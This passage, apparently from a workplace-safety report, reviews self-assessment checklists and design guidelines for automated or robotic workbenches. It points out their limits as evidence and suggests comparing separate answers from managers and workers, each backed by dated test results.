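Checklists are much cheaper than trials. *A Safety Readiness Tool* (Berx, 2023) presents an online self-assessment based on 23 risk factors, including tooling, trust, privacy and performance pressure. The firm's answers produce a score out of four. The published example scores 2.28, which counts as "elementary". Because the score depends on the firm's opinion of itself, it cannot be as precise as the two decimal places suggest.

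*Guidelines for the integration of cognitive ergonomics* (Gualtieri, Fraboni and colleagues, 2023) presents 53 design guidelines drawn from the research literature. Several concern the final say, such as letting users reject a proposed action plan, correct the robot in real time and set its level of autonomy. Outside researchers checked whether the guidelines were understandable and relevant, but nobody has yet shown that fewer errors are missed at benches that follow them. One guideline calls for a safety strategy that adapts to the user's preferences, which is lawful only as far as it creates no danger.

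Lists like these, including ALTAI, are most useful before the employer orders the bench, when adding a missing field to the screen costs very little. They are poor evidence that an existing bench works, because the person who fills them in often chose the equipment.

A checklist can be more useful if a manager, a technician and two workers fill it in separately. If the manager ticks "workers can overrule the camera" and the workers don't, the team knows to test that first. Each yes should include a date and a test result, such as "42 of 60 planted errors caught in March".
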